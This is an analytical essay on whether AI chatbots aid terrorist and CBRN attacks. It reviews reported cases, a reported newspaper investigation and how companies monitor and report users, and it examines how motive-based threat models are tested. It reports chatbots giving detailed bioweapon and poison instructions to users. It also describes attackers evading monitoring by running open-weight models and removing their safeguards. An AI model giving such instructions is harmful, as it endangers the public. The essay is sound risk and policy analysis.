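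On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion. Fortune (2025) reported that police found he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped somebody "build a particular device" (MPR News, 2025). That seems to overstate the evidence, because none of the questions the police described was clearly about building anything.

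In CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Livelsberger information already on the internet and warned him against illegal activities. The explosion caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel, according to an earlier article in Fortune (2025), although McMahill thought Livelsberger had planned something worse. Livelsberger, a soldier who had served two tours in Afghanistan, probably knew more about weapons than most lone attackers. ChatGPT may have saved him some searching, but he could very likely have carried out the attack without it.

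On 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus, 25, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself, injuring several other people and destroying the building. An FBI affidavit attributes the attack to "pro-mortalism" and antinatalism. The US Department of Justice summarises these views as a belief that people should not be born without their consent and that not existing is best. Of the attackers in the table, Bartkus came closest to wanting an end to human life, but he attacked a single clinic.

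The US Department of Justice charged Park, a man from Washington state who shared these views, and also cites records of conversations with an AI system. But Park seems to have mattered more than the AI system, because Bartkus seems to have depended on him for supplies. Prosecutors accused Park of sending Bartkus a large quantity of explosive ingredients in January and paying for more just before the attack, and Park had also spent two weeks at Bartkus's home, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported.

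The deadliest of these cases is the car bombing near Delhi's Red Fort on 10 November 2025, which reportedly killed 11 to 13 people. According to Outlook India's *Red Fort Blast Probe*, India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) blames a cell linked to al-Qaeda's Indian offshoot and alleges that its "in-house engineer", Jasir Bilal Wani, researched rockets and bombs on YouTube and ChatGPT. According to notes found by investigators, the group opposed democracy and wanted Islamic law in India.

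This doesn't show that ChatGPT contributed to those deaths. The Indian Express' *Red Fort blast accused used AI to learn how to build IED* quotes a passage of the charge sheet saying that Wani used ChatGPT for instructions on a rocket, but the attackers used a car. Investigators believe that parts he bought went into the car bomb, but that is a separate claim. The cell also had written manuals, several doctors, and about a year and a half to plan and test its devices. All of this comes from the prosecution.

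The evidence about armed groups is mostly second-hand. Breaking Defense reports that Islamic State has given its supporters a "Guide to AI Tools and Risks" and trains some of them in person. They have used AI mostly for propaganda, though some have asked for help with bombs and remote-controlled vehicles. The article also quotes a study that found Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, used AI to plan attacks, fix weapons and design explosive devices.

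Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, retells a more specific story from the *New York Times*. Boko Haram fighters reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify their motorcycles for jumping, practised a great deal, and then jumped well enough to carry out a successful attack. Pearl points out that a decent book on off-road riding would probably have helped them as much. The Breaking Defense article answers this kind of objection by arguing that people are more likely to use information when it is easier to get. Both points seem right. The fighters could have learned from a book, but as far as anyone knows they hadn't done so before they asked the chatbot. Their practice may also have mattered more than the chatbot's advice.

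Courts are also hearing claims that chatbots encourage people as well as inform them. In a case reported in Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026), a court heard that a "doomsday prepper" made an explosive device with encouragement from AI. The police raid on his apartment forced the evacuation of 80 properties. Such a claim needs the full chat log to support it, as do those in the lawsuits over the Florida and Canadian shootings.

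### A plot to make ricin

Investigators say that AI also played a part in at least one CBRN plot. In November 2025, police in Gujarat, India, arrested Ahmed Mohiuddin Saiyed, a 35-year-old doctor who was driving with three pistols. They say he had begun to make ricin, a toxin that can kill in small amounts. In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) charged him and two others with planning a mass poisoning in public places on behalf of Islamic State, according to News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026).

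The only evidence that Saiyed used AI is a lead investigator's remark to the *New York Times* that he had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search (The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reprints the article). OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information that was already online. Google said it didn't know enough to comment. The NIA's announcement of the charges, as News On AIR reported it, doesn't mention AI, and the *Times* dates the arrest to August, three months before the date Indian officials give. The remark may well be true, but no court has tested it yet.

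Even if the claim is true, AI may not have made much difference. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* reports that Saiyed hadn't finished making the poison, and that soon after the arrest police still didn't know how he meant to use it. He had a medical degree and a handler, whom police believe to be in Afghanistan. His two co-defendants had collected money and weapons for him. He seems to have the basic technical background described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, but he wasn't a lone actor and had people to help him.

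His biography fits several of the motives and triggers that analysts look for, though such a fit is easy to find in hindsight. He studied medicine in China, failed the exam he needed to practise in India, got divorced and became isolated, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed*. The NIA says his handler promised to make him Islamic State's "Amir", or leader, for South Asia (Hindustan Times, *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*). An ambitious man with a failed career might have found that offer hard to resist, but no trial has yet examined his motives. In August 2026 a court refused him bail, reasoning that a doctor must have known how serious ricin is (Chavda 2026, *અમદાવાદ*).

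ThePrint reports that a confidential tip-off led police to Saiyed. There is no public evidence that his questions to a chatbot led to his detection, or that AI helped anyone, in his case or the others above, to complete a CBRN weapon.

### The Wall Street Journal's investigation

On 25 July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. Its sources were current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies, together with policy advisers and weapons researchers. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons. Accounts of the article differ on the dates, but most date the first requests to the summer of 2025, after an upgrade to ChatGPT.

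ChatGPT answered at least some of these users in detail. Pearl reports that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could have followed the instructions, and that outside experts in biology and terrorism judged some of them "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the accounts but didn't tell the police. One user who asked about ricin also mentioned killing his parents, according to Mediafax's summary of the *WSJ* article.

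According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the *Journal* also reported that OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with little education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would hinder health researchers. That concern is legitimate, but the timing was uncomfortable if employees kept finding answers that worried them.

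OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can "identify and disrupt" attempts to get harmful biological information. It also says it goes to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. These statements don't contradict the *Journal*'s main claims. The bans are evidence that OpenAI could identify these users, although some had already received their answers.

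The number of requests is harder to interpret. "Hundreds" counts only the people OpenAI noticed, which depends on what its filters flag and how many conversations its staff review. Employees at several companies also told the *Journal* that questions about mass violence were becoming more common. That could mean more people want to kill, but it could equally reflect wider use of chatbots, better filters, or curiosity prompted by news about dangerous models. A rate would be more informative than a count, and OpenAI could publish one by reporting how many users it reviewed, how many it banned and why, without revealing what anybody asked.

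### Why a request is weak evidence of intent

People ask about mass-casualty weapons and poisons for many reasons. Students write essays about them, novelists need plots, and some readers of a news story about a ricin arrest will ask a chatbot what ricin is. Someone who asks about poisons may be at risk of suicide. Others may want to kill a spouse or parent, which is a good reason to intervene but isn't evidence about who seeks mass-casualty weapons.

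Some of the most alarming requests come from professionals testing the systems. The Star reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who has advised OpenAI and Anthropic, regularly questions chatbots about biological attacks, sometimes under an assumed identity. *New York Times* journalists have also tested whether ChatGPT would discuss a lethal virus. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) describes an exercise in which staff at Alice, an AI safety company, used anonymised accounts to imitate lone attackers in long conversations with several leading models. If such an imitation is good, the company receiving the requests should find them hard to tell from real ones. According to Mediafax, people who knew about the exchanges in the *Journal*'s story couldn't say whether the users were trying to make weapons or testing what the systems could do.

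The rarity of attackers makes the problem worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users and ten of them seriously intend to poison or infect people. Five of the ten ask about it openly, and about 500 of the other users (one in 200,000) do too. Only five of the 505 people who asked, about 1 per cent, seriously intend to harm anyone.

The request was still informative because it raised the chance that a particular user was dangerous about 100,000 times, from one in ten million to one in 100. A company that ignored such requests would lose useful information, but if it treated everyone who made them as a terrorist, it would be wrong 99 times out of 100.

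The other things a person writes can help a great deal in judging whether they are dangerous. Suppose that one in five of the dangerous askers also mentions wanting to kill somebody, compared with one in 500 of the harmless ones. The company should then expect that group to contain one dangerous person and one harmless person, so the chance that a given member is dangerous rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. On this reasoning, the user who mentioned killing his parents deserved much more attention than somebody who only asked how a poison works. Other useful signs would include trying to buy equipment, naming a real place or date, and persisting for many weeks after a refusal.

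A request can also seem harmless when the person making it is planning an attack. Livelsberger's question about the law on fireworks would have looked innocent at the time.

### When should companies tell the police?

US federal law doesn't generally require AI companies to report users who ask how to make weapons, so each company sets its own rule. OpenAI's standard of an "imminent and credible" risk makes sense for shootings, where a person may go from a plan to an attack within days. OpenAI still failed to alert the authorities about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whose account its staff had flagged.

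The standard works less well for CBRN weapons, because making one can take months or years. Someone in the second month of a year's work may be a credible threat but not yet an imminent one. A company that waits until the danger is imminent will miss most of the time when police could have stopped that person fairly safely. A better rule for these weapons would drop the imminence requirement but ask for stronger evidence of intent, such as a stated wish to kill together with signs of preparation.

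An opinion article in Breaking Defense calls for AI companies to work with police and intelligence agencies to find accounts that terrorists use, even when the conversations don't break the companies' rules. That would catch some people whose individual questions look harmless, but it would also expose many innocent people to police attention over ordinary conversations.

Even a narrower reporting rule has drawbacks. If a company reported all 505 people in the example, police would have to investigate about a hundred people for each dangerous one. That might be justified for a weapon that could kill thousands, but applying the same policy to every angry remark about violence would overwhelm police. People thinking about suicide might stop confiding in a chatbot that could have steered them towards help, and researchers might avoid asking legitimate questions. Many users also live outside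 the United States, so a company would have to decide which governments it trusts with a list of suspects.

Companies could reduce false alarms by identifying their scientific users. OpenAI already gives approved researchers access with fewer automatic restrictions, according to IBTimes UK. If most professionals who need help with sensitive biology use such a scheme, a request from outside it is more suspicious, and reviewers have fewer requests to read.

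The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the United States in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days, including those involving CBRN threats. The most serious would have to reach congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The requirement to report a model's capabilities would not make developers report who asked for help. Whether the bill would have covered the *Journal*'s users depends on whether a dangerous answer to one of them counts as a safety incident.

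AI industry leaders have also asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders. Screening orders has an advantage over reading chat logs, because an order is a material step towards a weapon, while people may ask a chatbot questions with no intention of acting on them.

### Who is missing from the data

People who have thought about being watched are the least likely to appear in a company's records. An attacker can download an open-weight model and run it on his own computer, where no company sees what he asks. Pearl notes that people can also alter such a model so that it no longer refuses.

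Klempner argues that safeguards on the best commercial models are worthwhile even though attackers could switch to open-weight models, because those models are less capable, especially at the hardest technical tasks, and switching takes effort. He adds that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. GovAI's estimates of how long lone actors persist follow the same pattern.

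The argument about capability is stronger than the one about effort. Klempner says that switching to an open-weight model and learning to remove its safeguards would be enough to double the work of an attack, but he gives no measurement. Under his rule, the share of people who carry on is inversely proportional to the effort. If an attack takes 26 weeks of work and switching adds one, the effort rises by about 4 per cent and the number of people who carry on falls by about 4 per cent. Switching would have to add six months to halve that number. It could take a beginner much longer than a week, but somebody who can't learn to run a model in six months is unlikely to make a biological weapon.

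Trained people may not need to hide their purpose, because much of what a weapon requires is ordinary science. A biologist can ask most of his questions without mentioning harm, and they will look like everyone else's. A novice is more likely to name the weapon he wants because he doesn't know enough to ask more specific questions. Company records therefore probably overrepresent novices and underrepresent experts, which is the opposite of the bias in the historical record of biological attacks.

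Court cases have a similar gap, because police can find a ChatGPT history on a phone or ask the company for it, but a wiped laptop may hold no trace of a model its owner ran on it. ChatGPT appears in so many of the known cases partly because it is popular and partly because investigators can easily find records of its use.

### Does being watched deter the capable?

Monitoring probably deters capable attackers more than impulsive ones. Capable people plan ahead, are more likely to know that companies review conversations, and often have a career to lose. They can also turn to textbooks, colleagues and open-weight models instead. Someone who is furious, deluded or expecting to die soon is less likely to care about being monitored. Livelsberger and Bartkus both died in their own attacks, so they are unlikely to have worried about prison, although they presumably didn't want to be stopped beforehand.

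A long project may also be easier to detect than a short one. If, for illustration, each conversation about a weapon had an independent 2 per cent chance of attracting a reviewer's attention, a person who had five such conversations would have about a 10 per cent chance of being noticed, and someone who needed a hundred would have an 87 per cent chance. Monitoring could therefore be a much bigger threat to a long biological project than to a shooting, though the chance of detection would be much lower for an expert whose questions look innocent.

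According to the NIA, members of the Delhi cell avoided WhatsApp and Telegram and used Signal to plan, an encrypted messaging app that one of them said "our experts consider … relatively safe". Yet their engineer allegedly used ChatGPT. He may not have thought of a chatbot as something another person might read, or he may have thought his questions were harmless enough. The case suggests that people who are careful about some technologies don't always avoid monitored services. Cells that are more consistently careful might never appear in evidence like this.

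Klempner suggests that knowing about surveillance is often enough to disrupt an attacker, and that companies could use this by requiring some proof of identity for sensitive help. He offers no direct evidence, but the proposal makes sense for people who need a commercial model and have no good substitute. Others who fear being watched may just switch to a different tool. A capable attacker who moves to a weaker model becomes less dangerous but harder to find.

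How a company handles suspicious conversations affects how much people fear it. Anyone who read about the *Journal*'s investigation learned that users who asked about biological weapons had lost their accounts and heard nothing from the police. Losing an account is a very small penalty for someone who can open another. A credible promise to report the most serious cases would probably deter more people, including some who are merely curious.

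Researchers could look for better evidence by interviewing convicted attackers, asking whether they knew a company might read their conversations with AI systems and whether that changed what they asked. These interviews would miss anyone careful enough not to get caught.

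## How models based on motive are tested

No single test would catch every kind of error in a model that explains attackers by their motives. Researchers can check whether independent readers assign the same motive to the same person, whether the model fits past cases its builders didn't use, whether its forecasts come true, and whether it matches what would-be attackers are doing now.

| Test | What passing it would show | What would remain unknown |
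|---|---|---|
| Coders agree | The motive categories are clear enough to use | Whether the categories are correct |
| Model fits unused past cases | The pattern extends beyond the cases that suggested it | Whether it still holds now that AI systems exist |
| Forecasts come true | The model can anticipate the kind of event it forecast | Whether it can anticipate much rarer events |
| Model matches current behaviour | It describes the people somebody has noticed | Whether the people nobody has noticed are similar |

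### Do independent coders agree?

To count motives, analysts read case files and assign each person to a category, which is called coding. Suppose two coders sort the attackers in the same 100 files into "ideology" and "revenge", and each puts 80 under ideology and 20 under revenge. They agree on 84, but if they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 68: 64 under ideology (0.8 × 0.8) and 4 under revenge (0.2 × 0.2).

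A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two coders' kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, only halfway between the agreement expected by chance (0) and perfect agreement (1).

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a motive is rare. Suppose two coders read 1,000 files and each decides that ten people wanted to kill all of humanity, but only two people are on both lists. The coders agree on 984 of the 1,000 files, while kappa is only about 0.19. They disagree about 16 of the 18 people whom either of them listed, so their 98 per cent agreement doesn't show that they can reliably recognise an omnicidal motive.

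Threat assessors use a checklist called the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, for people who might become lone terrorists. It lists eight warning behaviours that tend to come shortly before an attack and ten longer-term characteristics. Published studies of agreement between coders have found kappas between 0.69 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.895, which is very good. But the coders were judging whether each item was present, and assessors can use the checklist whatever a person's ideology, so this doesn't show that they would agree on why somebody wanted to attack. In *TRAP-18*, the publisher, MHS, tells assessors not to add up the items to reach a level of risk and leaves the final judgement to them.

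Coders would probably agree less about motives, because they have to infer them. In 97 of his 180 biological cases, Carus could not tell whether terrorists or criminals were responsible, a much coarser distinction than most motive categories require. GovAI accepted only about three of Torres's 15 case studies as close parallels to an epidemic attacker. GovAI and Torres were asking somewhat different questions, so the gap isn't a fair measure of agreement, but one that wide would greatly change any count of potential attackers.

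Researchers could cheaply test whether analysts agree about motives by giving several of them the same 50 files and reporting a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, for each motive. Analysts might agree more on narrow questions, such as whether an attacker expected to survive, than on labels such as "accelerationist" or "nihilistic".

Coders can agree closely and still make the same mistake. Two coders who had only the 2001 anthrax letters as evidence would both have seen Islamist slogans and classified the sender as a jihadist. Both would have been wrong if, as the FBI concluded, Bruce Ivins sent the letters.

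### Does the model fit cases it wasn't built on?

A model nearly always fits the cases its builders studied, because they chose its features to fit those cases. Back-testing is a stricter check. Researchers set some past cases aside, build the model on the rest, and see whether it gives the right answers for the ones they set aside.

Without this precaution, a researcher with only a few cases can mistake chance for a pattern. Suppose a researcher compares six violent groups, three of which sought a biological weapon, on 50 characteristics that have nothing to do with weapons. Each group has an even chance of having each characteristic. Any one characteristic then has a 1 in 32 chance of being shared by all three seekers and none of the others, or the reverse. The chance that at least one of the 50 will do this is about 80 per cent. For example, all three seekers might have been founded in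 the spring and the other three not. That pattern would probably break down if somebody checked a few more groups.

Researchers can use the cases they set aside to test a model only once. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009), a study by a group of scientific advisers for the US Department of Defense, explains that if a model does badly on the reserved cases and the researcher then improves it, those cases have helped to build the model and can no longer test it. Known attempts to obtain mass-casualty weapons are so few that researchers will soon run out of fresh ones. They can still change the model's settings slightly, and if tiny changes ruin the results, the builder has probably tuned the model to the cases used to build it.

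Hindsight causes a subtler problem. Someone coding Aum Shinrikyo's early sermons knows about its later sarin attacks, and will find menace in passages that would seem only strange coming from a harmless sect. Coders would do better if they read only documents from before a group's first attempt, mixed with documents of the same date from groups that never made one, without knowing which were which. That is hard to arrange for a group as famous as Aum, but much easier for obscure ones.

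In a test of a model, the groups that never sought a CBRN weapon matter as much as the groups that did. Suppose a model flags 18 of 20 groups that sought one. If it also flags 900 of 1,000 violent groups that didn't, it does not distinguish seekers from other violent groups. If it flags only 50 of the 1,000, about a quarter of the groups it flags are real seekers, which would be very useful. Testing the model only on the 20 seekers would give a score of 90 per cent in both cases.

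The choice of comparison also matters. An analyst usually needs to distinguish people who will attack from people who share their beliefs and grievances but won't, which is harder than distinguishing terrorists from the general public. Some groups counted as not seeking a weapon may have sought one in secret, which would make a good model look worse than it is.

TRAP-18 has been through part of this process. *Mitigating the threat of targeted violence*, written by the checklist's developer for Justice Trends, cites studies in which it distinguished attackers from non-attackers. These studies were "postdictive", meaning that the outcomes of the cases were already known, and some came from independent researchers. The developer has an interest in the result, and the 17 studies that reviewers had found by 2022 all applied the checklist to past cases. These studies are reasonable evidence that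 attackers and non-attackers differ on the checklist's items, but weaker evidence that an assessor who didn't know the outcome would have told them apart.

Statistical studies like McCann's include comparison cases, but their correlations may not hold in new data, as Poor Toulabi found when he reran Horowitz and Narang's models of state weapons programmes.

### Learning from smaller attacks

Because cases are scarce, researchers can test a model on common attacks and assume that rare ones follow the same pattern. Seismologists similarly use small earthquakes, which are frequent, to measure how quickly earthquakes become rarer as size increases, then extend the curve to estimate how often a huge one will occur.

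JASON tried this with a curve that Clauset and colleagues had fitted to deaths in terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2006. The curve gave about a 23 per cent chance that the period would include an attack as deadly as the one on New York on September 11, so that attack was not an extreme outlier. It gave about a 7 per cent chance of another in the following decade. *Rare Events* lists reasons to distrust this answer. The number of attacks may change over time. Different weapons also produce different curves, and there are no data to fit a curve for a weapon nobody has used yet. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) deals with part of the problem by using several possible curves and allowing for uncertainty about which is right, but this does not make up for the missing data on unused weapons.

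The method is even less reliable for models based on motive. A large earthquake may just be a small one that kept going, but an epidemic attack differs from a poisoning in motive as well as scale. Most poisoners want to kill a particular person, and few would want to cause an epidemic. A model could therefore explain poisonings very well and still be useless for explaining epidemic attacks.

Testing parts of a model separately makes more sense. JASON suggests asking, for example, whether rewarding the families of people who renounce terrorism reduces the share who return to it after release from custody. Researchers can answer that within a few years, and the answer would show whether family ties and money influence committed extremists, as many explanations based on motive assume.

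### What 50 quiet years can show

Suppose one analyst thinks that the chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic has been 1 per cent a year, and another thinks it has been 0.15 per cent. The second figure is GovAI's central estimate without AI coaching. The first is roughly its estimate with coaching, but it also lies within GovAI's 90 per cent range for the risk without it. If nobody has carried out such an attack in 50 years, the two analysts can calculate how likely that silence was:

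At 1 per cent a year: 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61

At 0.15 per cent a year: 0.9985⁵⁰ = 0.93

The quiet record barely separates the two estimates, because it was the likelier outcome under both. It favours the lower one by about 1.5 to 1, and it would take some 350 quiet years to favour it by 20 to 1. History is more useful against extreme claims. If the chance had been 10 per cent a year, the chance of 50 quiet years would have been only about 1 in 200.

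If AI raised the risk to 1 per cent a year tomorrow and kept it there, there would still be a 90 per cent chance of no attack in the next ten years, so ten years without an attack would not show that the warnings were wrong. An attack next year would favour the higher estimate by nearly 7 to 1. JASON concluded that nobody can validate a predictive model of an event that hasn't happened, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon".

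### The record of expert forecasts

The best-known forecasts of CBRN attacks come from a survey by Richard Lugar, an American senator who worked for years to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005), he sent questions to 132 experts in late 2004 and early 2005 and received 85 replies. He asked about a nuclear explosion in an attack by anyone, anywhere in the world, and about major terrorist attacks with other weapons. The last column of the table, calculated from the ten-year averages, gives the chance of no such attack in ten years if the average forecast was right.

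| Type of attack | Average forecast, five years | Average forecast, ten years | Chance of none in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16% | 29% | 71% |
| Biological | 20% | 33% | 67% |
| Chemical | 20% | 31% | 70% |
| Radiological | 27% | 40% | 60% |

Nearly 20 years later, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that none of these attacks had happened. The chemical forecast was arguably correct, depending on what counts as "major" and "numerous fatalities", because al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch was using crude chemical weapons in 2007.

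Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictive ability poor. That is too harsh for any single weapon, because every average forecast put the chance of an attack below 50 per cent. The four forecasts look worse together. If the risks were independent, the forecasts implied only a 20 per cent chance that none of the attacks would occur in ten years, and a 4 per cent chance over 20 years if the same risks continued. This is fairly good evidence that the averages were too high. It would be weaker if the risks tended to rise and fall together, and Lugar warned that they were not independent.

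The experts also disagreed far more than the averages show. Estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack within five years ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Booker and colleagues reconstructed the individual answers from the survey's charts and found that the type of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8 per cent of the variation. Most of the variation presumably came from differences between the experts. About three times as many answers fell between 50 and 59 per cent as in the range on either side, possibly because some experts said 50 per cent when they meant that they had no idea.

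The survey's headline figures are Lugar's estimates that the combined risk of an attack with any of these weapons was as high as 50 per cent over five years and 70 per cent over ten. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce either number from the averages or medians. But treating the four median forecasts as independent gives 48 and 67 per cent, so somebody may have done this and rounded up. If so, the figures rest on a calculation that Lugar's own report warns against.

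Lugar wrote that his survey was not a scientific poll, but its results are often repeated without that caution. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that refer to the survey, most of which take its results at face value. GovAI also mentions the 50 per cent estimate without the caution. A review of the 119 documents by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes a paper that presents the 29.2 per cent forecast as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, although Lugar had asked about the whole world.

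### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Lugar's experts agreed much more closely about how many countries would get nuclear weapons. Of the 77 who answered for the next ten years, 60 expected two to five new nuclear powers, and only eight expected fewer than two. Those eight were right, since there was at most one, North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006. The consensus for the next 20 years was further off, with 46 of 63 experts expecting four to ten new nuclear powers and only three expecting fewer than two.

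The experts read the same journals, attended the same conferences and worried about the same countries, so their answers were not 77 independent pieces of evidence. Such agreement can show what a profession believes at the time, but the belief may rest on a single unchecked assumption. The experts and forecasters who reviewed GovAI's estimates also reached similar medians, but they were reviewing GovAI's own argument and evidence.

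GovAI cites a 2011 article in which Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar, argued that mental shortcuts distort forecasts of CBRN terrorism. Optimists, pessimists and pragmatists in that debate draw on the same few cases but reach strikingly different conclusions. If the chance of an attack is 1 per cent, people can still think it likely because a vivid case like Aum Shinrikyo is easy to imagine, or think it impossible after a long quiet period.

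A forecast can also be too vague to score. In December 2008 a commission created by the US Congress warned that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. Physics Today's *Preventing an attack* (2009) notes that the warning applied only if governments failed to take urgent action. When no catastrophe came, the commission could have said either that it was wrong or that governments had listened. The forecast might also have come true on a technicality, because American law counts ordinary bombs as weapons of mass destruction, and prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using one in 2013. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* criticizes the commission for never explaining how it arrived at "more likely than not". That criticism is fair, because readers need to see the commission's reasoning to correct it.

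An occasional success can be just as misleading. JASON describes how the Chinese authorities correctly predicted a magnitude 7.5 earthquake at Haicheng in the 1970s, partly from the odd behaviour of animals. The authorities gave no warning of the 1976 earthquake that killed a quarter of a million people. In the late 1990s there were more than 30 widely publicised earthquake warnings in China, none of them accurate, and the government introduced penalties for inaccurate warnings. If a model is right 1 per cent of the time, its promoters can still cite one success for every hundred predictions, so a fair test has to count every prediction.

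Newer surveys are more careful. The Open Nuclear Network (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate forecasting. The median participant spent nine hours on its two questionnaires. Both groups answered the same questions, so their answers can be compared. But the superforecasters must have earned their reputation on questions whose answers are now known, so their record doesn't show how well they judge the risk of a nuclear war.

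*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2016) found that specialist knowledge improved long-range forecasts on some topics but not others. Accuracy fell faster over time on the topics where expertise hadn't helped with shorter forecasts. In the paper's tests of alternative outcomes, the experts' advantage would have grown if Iran had obtained a nuclear weapon before 2022 and disappeared if a nuclear war had occurred before then. A single rare event can therefore reverse a judgment about how well a group forecasts, and until it happens the group may look better or worse than it is.

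### Does the model match what people are doing now?

Checking a model against current evidence can reveal mistakes sooner than waiting for an attack. If a model predicts that most people who seek these weapons are misanthropes acting alone, but police keep arresting jihadists with a handler abroad, then the model is wrong or the people arrested are unrepresentative of those who seek the weapons. An unrepresentative sample is always a possible explanation, because every source of current evidence over-represents some kinds of people.

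| Evidence | People it shows best | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' usage records | Novices who name the weapon they want | Misses people who use open-weight models or ask innocent-looking questions |
| Police investigations | Suspects whom police were already watching, and careless ones | Reflects police priorities and the prosecution's account |
| Interviews with offenders | Survivors who got caught and agree to talk | Faulty memory, self-justification and hope of a lighter sentence |
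| Simulation exercises | Volunteers playing attackers | Players act on the organisers' ideas about motive |

An undercover officer may also influence the result by offering a weapon that the suspect hadn't considered. The case would then show that the suspect was willing to accept the weapon, but not that he would have looked for it. Coders should record who first suggested the weapon.

Interviews can reveal motives that no other source does, but an offender's explanation may change with his circumstances. Theodore Kaczynski admitted in his private journal that he wanted revenge, but he would probably have presented himself to an interviewer as the principled revolutionary of his manifesto. Researchers can check what offenders say after their arrest against their earlier letters, online searches and purchases.

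JASON examined a planned American exercise in which officials from several agencies would play for two hours a day for a month, looking for terrorist plots hidden in a stream of ordinary information. At least three plots would take place or be under way during the month. The players would know there were plots to find, whereas real analysts nearly always look at data that contain none. The organisers had also split the clues between agencies, a design that rewarded sharing information and was based on the assumption that failure to share was the main obstacle. JASON suggested running the exercise many times, usually with no plot in it, and giving the people playing terrorists more freedom to change their plans.

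Exercises like this can test whether investigators would notice a plot, but they provide almost no evidence of how many people would start one. Volunteers, however skilled, are only pretending to want mass death, so they won't give up the plot out of fear of prison or concern for their families, as a real plotter might.

A pattern that appears in several sources is more credible because the sources have different biases. Historical cases of biological attack overrepresent trained people, and company records probably overrepresent novices. If the same motive were common in both, neither bias would easily explain it.

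### Why a good model still can't screen the public

Even a model that passed all these tests could be useless for finding attackers in a large population. GovAI's central estimate is that 0.03 per million capable science graduates would try to make a virus in a given year. If that rate applied to all 20 million science graduates, capable or not, 0.6 people a year would try. Suppose a government screens all of them with a test that is 99 per cent accurate for attackers and non-attackers alike:

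Attackers correctly flagged: 0.6 × 0.99 ≈ 0.6

Innocent people wrongly flagged: 20,000,000 × 0.01 ≈ 200,000

Police would have to investigate more than 300,000 innocent people for every attacker they found. To flag only one innocent person per attacker, the test could be wrong about at most three in every 100 million innocent people, and no test of human intentions is nearly that accurate.

A second test wouldn't easily solve the problem. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, it would reduce the 200,000 to 2,000. But two tests of motive would probably make many of the same mistakes, because a novelist flagged by one is likely to be flagged by the other.

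JASON complained that people working on detection had hardly discussed how many false alarms would be acceptable. Catching a larger share of real plots usually means that a larger share of alarms are false. A system that flagged everybody would never miss an attacker, but it would be unusable because nearly all its alarms would be false. The Cato Institute's *Report to DoD* treats JASON's findings as support for its author's 2006 argument that searching personal data for predictive patterns won't uncover terrorist plots.

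The same test could be very helpful with people who have already worried others. Suppose relatives, teachers and colleagues report 1,000 people to the police, and ten of them are planning an attack. A test that is 99 per cent accurate would flag about ten attackers and ten innocent people, so about half of those flagged would be dangerous. Threat assessors use TRAP-18 with people who have already come to their attention. A model of motives is therefore more useful for deciding which reports to take most seriously than for searching for suspects among people nobody has reported.

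### The case for using untested models

Governments and AI companies can't wait 350 years for better data, because they have to decide this year how strong their safeguards should be. Any decision depends on some belief about how many people would attack, and others can criticise that belief only if it is written down.

An explicit model makes it easier to see where people disagree. GovAI notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, two scholars of nuclear terrorism, used similar models and came to vastly different conclusions. Because the models were similar, most of the disagreement had to come from the numbers they put in, which readers could compare one by one. GovAI has put its own model online as a calculator, so a reader who thinks its estimate of willing attackers is ten times too high can lower that number and see how the expected deaths change.

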